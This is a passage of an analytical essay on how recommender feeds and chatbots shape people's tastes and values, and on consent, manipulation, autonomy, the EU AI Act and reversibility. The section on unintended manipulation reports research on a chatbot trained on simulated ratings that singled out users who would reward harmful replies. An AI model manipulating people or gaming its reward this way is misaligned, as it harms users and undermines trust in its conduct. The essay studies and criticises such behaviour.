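Matz and colleagues measured the agents' choices, so neither study shows that any person changed. In the second study, the researchers showed some participants the lists in random order and others in an order chosen by a generic or personalised AI. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied the participants' choices were, which suggests that people's own choices are fairly robust. Someone who stopped using an agent might return to their old variety at once, but testing this would require a study of people who had relied on one for months.

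### The diversity paradox

Recommenders sometimes seem to make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) examined it by simulating two years of shopping and music listening, based on the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each time simulated users picked an item, they had a fixed chance of taking it from the recommender's top 20, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers varied this chance from zero to 100%, tried eight recommenders and updated each one every month.

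The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly someone divides their consumption among items. It is 0 if they divide it evenly and approaches 1 if nearly all of it goes to one item. At the end of a two-year period, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, the effect was small and depended on the recommender, but total purchases usually became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance.

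But the researchers also tracked users over the two years and found that each person's consumption became steadily less even, regardless of how much they relied on recommendations. They concluded that the widening was illusory.

That conclusion doesn't follow if narrowing means a fall compared with what people would have done without the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline at every simulated level of reliance, including zero, so much of it must come from something other than the recommendations. A likely cause is the rule for users' own choices, which takes 40% of the candidates from the things the user has already consumed most. Comparing users over time has the same weakness as a before-and-after log. It is better to compare users who follow recommendations with users who don't at the same date, and on Last.fm the followers' behaviour was less narrow.

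Even that comparison is weaker than it sounds, because this version of the Gini coefficient counts only items the person has consumed. Someone who plays two songs ten times each scores 0, or perfectly even, while someone who plays one song ten times and ten others once each scores 0.41 and so counts as less varied, despite having heard 11 songs. The researchers acknowledge that one recommender's improvement on Last.fm came from people dividing their attention differently among familiar music, without exploring more.

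### What remains after people stop using a chatbot

Writing with chatbots can make people's work more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more similar. Only a few studies have tested whether such effects continue after people stop using AI.

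*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment with 61 college students. Some used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, and the rest worked alone. Those with ChatGPT produced more creative work, but the advantage disappeared when they worked without it on the seventh day and about a month later. Their ideas also became more alike, and stayed that way after they stopped using it. The students may have picked up a shared style or remembered some of the same suggestions. The sample is small, and greater similarity between students doesn't show that any one student's ideas became less varied.

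An experiment on values found an effect that faded much faster. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, three in total. For the second, some could talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without making recommendations or promoting values.

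Right after the conversation, people who had used a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. By the next dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, it had shrunk almost to zero. The chatbots had moved people in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values or advice had become more alike. What people care about can therefore shift without detectable narrowing.

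Other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks when the researchers had told it to change them. Neutral chats had no effect. How long an effect lasts may depend on whether the chatbot was told to persuade, though the two studies measured different things.

Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal these changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who relied heavily on AI to write an essay rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI did. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

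### Barrier to exit

A person whose tastes have changed may keep getting recommendations that suit their old ones. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed the barrier to exit measure mentioned earlier to estimate how much effort a user must make before a recommender detects the change.

The calculation starts with a score for the user's interest in a category during each period:

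interest = Σ (how well each item fits the category × the user's rating of it)

Suppose a reader rates two books in a month. One is clearly a thriller, with a fit of 0.9, and gets 4 stars. The other has a fit of 0.2 and gets 5 stars. The reader's interest in thrillers that month is 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.6.

The method then sets an upper and a lower limit, two standard deviations above and below the recent average. A user has changed their taste if their interest goes from above the upper limit to below the lower one. The barrier to exit is the sum of the interest scores in between:

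barrier to exit = Σ interest, over the periods between the two crossings

Suppose the limits stay at 8 and 2. A reader whose monthly scores are 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1 has a barrier of 6 + 5 + 4, or 15. Another reader, with scores of 9, 5 and 1, has a barrier of 5.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He was testing the theory that companies make customers' preferences harder to change so that they can predict customers more easily. After allowing for how many books people rated, he found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades.

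This is weak evidence that Amazon's recommender trapped anyone. The formula doesn't include what the system recommended, and Rystrøm had no record of it. A reader who gradually loses interest in thrillers gets a high score even if the recommender responds at once, or if there is no recommender. The measure also gives no score to anyone who never crosses the lower limit, including the people who found it hardest to get away.

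The data are also limited. Only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users had a score, and most of them were unusually active. The early years had few observations. Amazon's ratings serve mainly to inform other shoppers, and Rystrøm thinks its recommendations probably depend more on what people browse and buy than on ratings. He says the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

The YouTube bots measure the same thing more directly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from the viewing history of someone who watched a lot of far-right material, then videos from a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar suggestions looked like those of a moderate viewer. The homepage changed more slowly and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. When the bots had started with 120 videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as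 fast but the homepage took longer. The researchers controlled what the bots watched, so any delay must have come from YouTube and not from a viewer who was slow to change.

### Withdrawing the system

Suppose a trial finds that people with a certain feed watch a narrower range of videos than people without it. The feed may have buried the alternatives, or people may have stopped wanting them. Researchers could find out by restoring the alternatives, or withdrawing the feed altogether, and seeing whether people's viewing widens again:

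1. Show everyone the same open menu of videos, outside the feed, and record what they choose.
2. For several months, give half of them, chosen at random, the feed and the other half a plain list of everything available.
3. Give everyone the plain list.
4. Compare the two groups' viewing immediately and again some months later, and repeat the open menu both times.

The table shows how far the feed group's average entropy might lag behind the other group's under three explanations. The figures are invented.

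| Explanation | With the feed | First week after withdrawal | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed hid options that people still wanted | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| People had forgotten the alternatives or fallen into a habit | 1 bit | 0.8 bits | 0.1 bits |
| People wanted different things | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |

The share of the narrowing that has disappeared is

recovery = 1 − (gap after withdrawal ÷ gap with the feed)

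In the second row, recovery is 20% after a week and 90% after three months. Measuring only after a week would therefore make a habit look like a lasting change in what people want. Researchers could also tell some participants about the alternatives when the feed ends. If those participants recover much faster, the others were probably slower because they didn't know what was available.

The open menu is needed because viewing could also widen again for a harmless reason. A feed that has correctly identified a football fan will serve mostly football, and the fan's viewing will widen when a plain list replaces the feed and makes football harder to find. If the fan chose mostly football from the open menu both before and after, the feed was serving a taste they already had.

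Spotify's experiment was almost a withdrawal test, because Holtz and colleagues kept tracking the subscribers until mid-July 2019. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. This suggests that two weeks of personalised recommendations had little lasting effect on what people wanted to hear. But Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone in late May, so after that the groups may have looked alike because both had it.

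Switching off an algorithm doesn't necessarily remove its influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

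Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm still influenced what they saw. The people who started on the chronological feed were a self-selected quarter of the sample, so they may also have been easier to influence. The study measured the direction of people's opinions, not the range of what they read.

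A withdrawal test on a service like X would therefore need an extra group whose followed accounts and other settings are restored to their starting state. If reading widens in this group but not among people who keep their new settings, the narrowing persisted because of the settings. If both groups stay narrow for months, even after hearing about the alternatives, a change in what they want is the more likely explanation.

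## Consent, openness and a person's own judgement

A withdrawal test can show that a feed has changed what someone wants, but not whether they have grounds for complaint, because they might have asked for a feed that would turn them into a football fan. Most people's first criterion is consent, which distinguishes a saver who asked for a locked account from a shopper who joined Prime by accident.

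### What valid consent needs

The most detailed rules about consent come from medicine. A patient's agreement to an operation is valid if they know the risks and the other treatments, can weigh them up, and could realistically refuse. Medical ethicists often add that nobody should have manipulated the patient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It describes a patient who could refuse a drug but takes it mainly because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would upset the doctor. Deciding whether consent is valid therefore also means deciding what counts as manipulation.

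Many ways of becoming predictable fall far short of these conditions, but the locked savings accounts in the Philippines came close, since the terms were simple and most people offered an account turned it down.

### Where consent fails

Some harmless rules make people's behaviour more predictable without their consent. Nobody asks new drivers which side of the road they would like to use, and most Swedes who voted in the 1955 referendum opposed driving on the right, which they later had to do. Requiring drivers to keep right is still acceptable, so consent isn't always necessary.

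Online services ask for consent, but they bury the request in long terms. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing it. Reading them all still wouldn't tell that person much about a feed, because the company itself can't predict how the feed will affect a particular person's tastes. People may also have no real alternative to accepting, because refusing may mean giving up a service that their friends or employer rely on.

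Consent can also come from preferences that the influence has already shaped, and the more effectively an influence shapes people's wants, the more readily they will consent to it. The viewer would now agree to a feed of football clips, but that may be partly because of a year spent watching them, just as the fox in the fable thought the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them.

One person's consent can expose other people. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein recalls how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Only about 270,000 people had used the quiz app, so each of them exposed more than 300 others on average, mostly friends who didn't know. The firm's profiles probably changed few votes, but the friends still lost control of their data.

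A firm may not need data about a person to forecast their behaviour. Suppose 1,000 customers let a shop track them, and the shop learns that most people with a certain phone in a certain district will pay $10 for something it usually sells for $6. It can then charge $10 to everyone with that phone in that district, including those who refused tracking. The ZipRecruiter experiment similarly used some customers' responses to set prices for others.

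### Replies on behalf of consent

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a country's laws just by travelling on its highways. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Staying is a sign of consent only if leaving is a reasonable option. Tacit consent is therefore more convincing for someone who keeps using one of several similar music apps than for a driver, who has no other roads to use.

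Other philosophers appeal to what people would agree to. Drivers with no convention about which side of the road to use would accept a rule choosing either side, because either is safer than having no rule. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made can't bind anybody. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Forcing the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday would be unfair. The drivers' imaginary agreement is persuasive only because the rule benefits them, so the benefit justifies the rule and the agreement adds little.

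People can also consent to a way of making decisions without consenting to each result. Most Swedes who opposed driving on the right presumably accepted parliamentary elections, and they could vote against the members who had approved the change. Online services rarely offer anything comparable. Facebook let its users vote on policy changes for a few years, then proposed in 2012 to stop. In the last vote, 88% of about 670,000 voters opposed the proposal. But the result would have been binding only if 30% of users, roughly 300 million people, had voted, so Facebook went ahead.

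None of this helps when an influence has already changed what someone wants, so the obvious remedy is to ask them beforehand. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its recommender account for the answer. It could also ask users after a change whether they approve. If someone asks for 20 minutes a day, spends 90 and regrets it, the company can hardly claim to have had their consent, but the case is harder if they are delighted with the extra time.

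Carroll and colleagues admit that companies have an interest in ignoring some of the answers, and that it may be wrong to respect some people's wishes. A person's earlier self also isn't always the better judge, as with the pupil who once found poetry dull.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of manipulation, and all of them have trouble with some ordinary case. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion are open, since the target normally knows about the argument or the threat. By this definition, nutrition labels in a canteen aren't manipulative, but putting the salad at eye level plausibly is, because customers don't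 notice its effect on them. Susser and colleagues add that the benefits might still justify it.

Deliberately steering someone can be wrong even when some influence on them is unavoidable, so defenders of nudging need to say more than that something has to go at eye level on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. A man who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door still wrongs him.

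Nagging is a problem for this definition. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what the teenager is doing, but many people would still call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, and argue that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. People often can, but the participants who gave up a guaranteed dollar had been told openly that an AI had predicted their choice, although they didn't know the AI was a sham.

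Other accounts focus on how manipulation affects a person's reasoning. A subliminal message that could make people buy Coke would bypass their reasoning altogether, but hardly any real influence does that, and nagging certainly doesn't. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include too much, such as frightening pictures about the dangers of smoking or smart clothes at a job interview.

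The philosopher Massimo Renzo suggests that manipulators use people's reasoning against them, rather than bypassing it, by interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Suppose a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive an operation, knowing that fewer would agree to it if they heard that 10% die. The patient reasons from a description the surgeon chose for its effect. Even if the operation is the right choice, the patient may be making it for the wrong reason, which is enough for manipulation on Renzo's account.

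The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to give someone a faulty state of mind. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, emotions and attention can all be faulty, because beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways, getting him to believe that his wife is unfaithful, feel murderous jealousy and fixate on a handkerchief. The definition also fits Amazon's offer page, where the buttons drew attention to free delivery and away from the subscription.

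Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. Whether someone is manipulating another person depends on whether they think that person's resulting state of mind would be faulty. On this account, a friend who sincerely but wrongly spreads panic about a harmless food is not a manipulator. That seems right for friends, but the definition is hard to apply to a recommender system, which may have no view about which fears are reasonable.

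Nagging is also a problem for Noggle's original account, because the parent may have no false beliefs. In 2025 he widened the account to define manipulation as getting someone to make any kind of mistake, including giving in against their own better judgement. A parent who still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it just to stop the nagging makes this kind of mistake. A parent who calmly decides that a peaceful weekend is worth the money does not, even though the teenager behaved the same way.

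Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover all manipulation, but in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice* he describes it as trickery that stops people from using their capacity to deliberate. One of the test cases in his book is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and doesn't mention $90 in extra fees. A guest who compares it with a hotel that charges $250 in total will book the first hotel and pay $40 more. The advertised rate may be accurate, but the guest had no chance to compare the full prices.

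In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a chapter of the same book, Sunstein (2025) argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. He is more cautious about a general legal right, which might be too vague or forbid too much. He would start by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, which he compares to theft.

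The comparison suits Prime well but is less helpful with another of Sunstein's test cases, a feed that learns what each user is likely to click until some teenagers seem addicted. The feed has no hidden fee, and the teenagers might well say that they chose every video. A reviewer in the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, called Sunstein's approach extremely limited, partly because many people have no real choice to protect.

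### Systems that nobody meant to manipulate people

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator who is trying to influence someone. Carroll and colleagues examine AI systems that influence people in ways their designers never planned, and propose four axes for describing them:

- Incentive: influencing people would improve the system's score in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective, and isn't just influencing people by accident. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
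- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

The table applies the axes to three examples.

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed trained on months of clicks | Yes, if narrower tastes bring more clicks | Unclear | High, because viewers can't see how it chooses | Disputed |
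| Chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings | Yes | Some evidence, because it picked out the users who would reward harmful replies | High | Clear, if real users had followed its advice |
| Maths tutor that a pupil asked for | Yes | Yes | Low | None, if the pupil learns |

The feed can therefore have an incentive to change people, and can do so covertly, even if neither the company nor the software intends to. The tutor has both an incentive and an intent to change the pupil, but these aren't enough to make the influence objectionable, because a pupil can meaningfully agree to lessons that are supposed to change them.

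Researchers could measure intent by changing a system's circumstances and seeing whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence. For example, if viewers stopped responding to dramatic titles and a video feed found another way to keep them watching, its influence would look less accidental. Harm is harder to measure because it depends on what the system is compared with. The alternative could be random videos, the newest videos first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and the system might leave a user better off than one of these would and worse off than another.

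Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A parent nagged by a teenager doesn't fit this division, since nagging is hardly coercion.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that people who influence others without caring whether their methods show them good reasons are manipulating them, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. A company that tries out thousands of page designs and keeps whichever gets the most clicks fits this description, even if none of its staff know why the winning design works. This seems the most useful of the accounts for automated systems, because it directs attention to what the company chose to check.

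### Raz on autonomy

Autonomy is a broader criterion than consent, because it concerns a person's whole life and not a single agreement. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that people are autonomous if they at least partly shape their own lives. To do so, they need the mental capacities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation.

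Raz used two imaginary people to explain that whether someone has an adequate range of options depends on what the options are, not only on how many there are. A man trapped in a pit has enough food, but can decide only trivial things, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman alone on an island is hunted by a dangerous animal and has to spend all her effort on staying alive, so all her choices are about survival.

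This explains why a rule about which side of the road to drive on is harmless even though nobody consented to it. Drivers lose the option of keeping left, but that option was worth very little, and they can still go anywhere. The viewer also has adequate options and normal mental capacities, so any complaint must be about their independence.

Raz distinguished two ways of violating a person's independence. Coercion reduces the person's options, as when a robber's threat removes the option of keeping both money and life. Manipulation leaves the options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

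Hiding an option doesn't fit neatly into either category. The canteen manager who takes soup off the menu board reduces what newcomers can choose, as a coercer would. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could have coercive power over people who rely on it if it hides results for its own purposes. But Sunstein points out that coercion typically depends on being open. A robber's victim has to hear the threat, for example. Hiding the soup works only if customers don't find out, so they have fewer options and also choose on bad information.

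Manipulation doesn't always leave a person less autonomous, however. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He interfered with her judgement that day but probably left her more in charge of her life. It would still have been better to help her without manipulation, if he could have.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough that questions her habits and suggests better reasons for living differently. She drops several old friends, takes up triathlon training and endorses all of it on reflection. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her, because its influence seems overpowering. But Cordula uses the app for this purpose, so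 someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could deny that it manipulated her. Klenk and Hancock have better support for their more modest conclusion that researchers should test whether a technology reduces people's autonomy instead of inferring this from a definition.

### Control without interference

Raz's condition of independence concerns what people do to one another, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone can control another person without doing anything. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an order or a punishment. But the master could interfere at any time and for any reason, so the slave has to speak carefully and keep him in a good mood. Pettit concluded that freedom requires protection from other people's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

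He also held that people can remain free despite interference if they can control it. A law about which side to drive on interferes with drivers, but voters and courts can hold the government to account. A shop owner who gets nearly all their customers through one platform's search results has less control over the platform. The platform may never have demoted the shop, but the owner will still try to guess what the platform wants and do it, which makes the owner more predictable without any intervention. Performative power, the measure described earlier, includes this kind of unused power.

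Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Otherwise almost everyone would be unfree, since any group of strangers could overpower a person walking alone. The shop owner's case partly undermines this objection. The owner gives things up every day to keep the risk low, so a low risk doesn't show that the power does them no harm.

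Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that people have a "right to the future tense", meaning a right to imagine a future, intend it and make it happen, such as by promising. In her account, companies that sell predictions of behaviour compete to make them more certain, and the surest way is to shape the behaviour. They then decide a future that the person should have decided. For example, commuters who promise to meet a friend on the train and commuters whose travel app has quietly steered them onto it are both predictable, but only the first group decided what would happen.

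The writer Cory Doctorow objected in 2020 that Zuboff too readily believes technology companies' boasts about their power over people. Companies that sell advertising have an incentive to exaggerate that power, and he thinks their monopolies explain more of the harm. The lack of strong evidence that recommenders have changed people's tastes supports part of his objection. The right Zuboff proposes is also hard to apply. A friend's advice shapes people's futures too, so she needs an account of manipulation or domination to explain why a company's influence is different.

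### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead people to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

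The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the European Commission published its non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, which explain that the ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. Citing a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the guidelines note that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack. The ban could apply even if the provider only wanted to help people get fit. It doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken proper precautions.

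Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. This is a high standard, and few users of any feed could say how it affects them. Openness isn't a complete defence either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban also protects people who know about a technique but can't resist it, so the law is broader in this respect than the hidden-influence account.

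The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower. Authorities must consider how severe and widespread the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether the effects last. The European Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could well cover a chatbot that encouraged vulnerable people to act on destructive wishes, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a feed that turned someone with four interests into a football fan, whatever methods the feed used.

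The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the authorities have a new tool for receiving complaints. By early December there seemed to be no publicly reported penalty under the manipulation ban, so it's still unclear how the authorities will interpret "significant harm".

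The EU has since amended Article 5, but not the manipulation ban. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The other covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person, unless that person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The ban on intimate images therefore depends on consent, which the manipulation ban doesn't mention. The consent must come from the person in the picture, so a user who accepts an app's terms can't give it on their behalf.

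## Mutual benefit and the ability to go back

A company that can't show that people properly consented to its service can still argue that the service makes them better off, and that anyone who disagrees is free to leave. These arguments appeal to mutual benefit and reversibility, the other two common criteria for telling cooperation from control.

### Better off than what?

Whether someone benefits from a service depends on what we compare the service with. Suppose a viewer uses a feed that shows mostly football clips. The table gives invented values, in dollars a month, for this feed and three alternatives.

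| | Value to the viewer | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 0 | 0 |
| The football feed | 12 | 9 |
| A varied feed, which the platform would have to offer if viewers could easily switch to a rival | 20 | 6 |
| A plain list, which the viewer would have asked for at the start | 17 | 3 |

Compared with no service, the football feed leaves the viewer $12 a month better off and the platform $9 better off. If the varied feed is the fair alternative, the football feed leaves the viewer $8 worse off and the platform $3 better off. Compared with the plain list, it leaves the viewer $5 worse off and the platform $6 better off. The varied feed would have suited the viewer best, but they wouldn't have thought to ask for it, so a fair offer isn't always the one a person would choose.

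Companies tend to prefer to compare their service with having no service, because people rarely keep using something they find worse than nothing. Some arrangements fail even this test, as when customers joined Prime by accident and lost money on a service they never used.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that exploitation can leave both people better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would rather pay than die, so both gain, but the hiker gains less than from a fair sale. The seller can demand so much because the hiker is almost certain to say yes.

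It is surprisingly hard to explain why the price is unfair, because the hiker gets most of the gain. If the hiker values their life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, the sale creates a gain of about $1 million, and the hiker gets 99.9% of it. If they split the gain equally, the seller could charge about $500,000.

Wertheimer answered that a fair price is what something would cost in a competitive market where neither side lacks information or is under undue pressure. If water would cost $2 in that market, the hiker has overpaid by $998. John Locke held a related view in the 17th century. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine if that was the going rate there. But he thought it unfair to charge a captain in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. By Locke's standard, a personalised price is unjust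 if the seller raises it because a particular customer can't refuse.

Critics reply that pressure doesn't always make a price unfair. Someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich than they otherwise would, and nobody has wronged them. Wertheimer's test is also hard to apply to a free feed, because viewers give their attention instead of money and there is no obvious market price.

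Some philosophers defend unequal deals by comparing them with no deal at all. A trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a hurricane helps the buyers, while someone who stays at home helps nobody. If we don't blame the person who stays at home, it seems odd to blame the trader. This argument is called the nonworseness claim, and most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt it. The comparison could equally show that staying at home is worse than we thought. Richard argues in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that rejecting the claim doesn't fully defeat the defence of low-wage jobs, which also relies on Wertheimer's idea that exploitative prices come from defective markets. Ferguson challenges the common view that unfairness makes these deals wrong in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*. The nonworseness claim covers only deals that don't harm outsiders.

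People may also not realise that they could have had a better deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 employees let Claude models bargain over their used belongings. In two of the four versions of the market, people were randomly assigned an agent that ran on either the company's strongest model at the time or its smallest. On average, the stronger model sold an item for $2.68 more and bought one for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the smaller model sold it to the same buyer for $38.

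Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. A seller who gets $38 for an unwanted bike is still better off than if they had kept it, and can't see the $65 deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of ignorance as a possible reason to interfere with a deal that benefits both sides. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the experiment can't show how large such gaps would be in an ordinary market.

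### Judging a benefit by preferences it has changed

Even a comparison with the right alternative can mislead if the service has changed what the person values. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI later, whichever they had first chosen.

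In another study, run with OpenAI, 981 people were asked to talk to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Suppose someone would have rated talking to a friend 7 and talking to an AI 4 at the start of the month, but rates them 5 and 7 at the end. Replacing the friend with the AI left this person 3 points worse off by the earlier ratings and 2 points better off by the later ones. They may have learned that the AI was kinder than they expected, in which case the later ratings are better informed. They may also have just got used to it.

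### Four kinds of reversibility

Someone who wants to go back to how things were may need four things: permission to leave, the means to leave, their old habits and tastes, and other people who will leave with them. A company that says its users can leave at any time usually means only that they have permission. Amazon, for example, always allowed customers to cancel Prime, even when cancelling took six clicks.

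People may be free to leave a service but lose too much by leaving. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms and estimated how much they would need to be paid to give one up for a month. The averages ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Personal connections accounted for about $6 of the value of X (8.1%) and $24 of the value of Facebook (23.7%). Letting people take their contacts to a rival service might therefore reduce what they lose by leaving Facebook, but most of the loss would remain.

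Relying on AI can also weaken the skills people need to go back to working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that relying on AI made people more likely to give up on tasks and worse at doing them alone. The effect was concentrated among people who used the AI to get direct answers, who made up 61% of the AI group in one experiment. They chose to use the AI this way, so some of them may have been less persistent to begin with.

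People who do leave may not recover their earlier habits. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who had used the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched, because of the accounts they had followed while using it. The students in *When ChatGPT is gone* also kept producing ideas that were more alike after they stopped using ChatGPT.

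A larger experiment was more encouraging. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the other group's. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

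Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The group that had stopped using AI for longer also reported using it less, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use. People may therefore have kept some of their recovered social habits after returning to the tool. However, almost 30% of participants didn't answer the final survey, and knowing how long they had gone without AI may have influenced the answers of those who did.

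Nobody had measured these people's loneliness before they first used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether it returned to its original level. Returning to the starting point also isn't always the right test. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI. Someone who starts using a feed at 15 and gives it up at 20 can't go back to being 15, but might come to resemble 20-year-olds who never used it.

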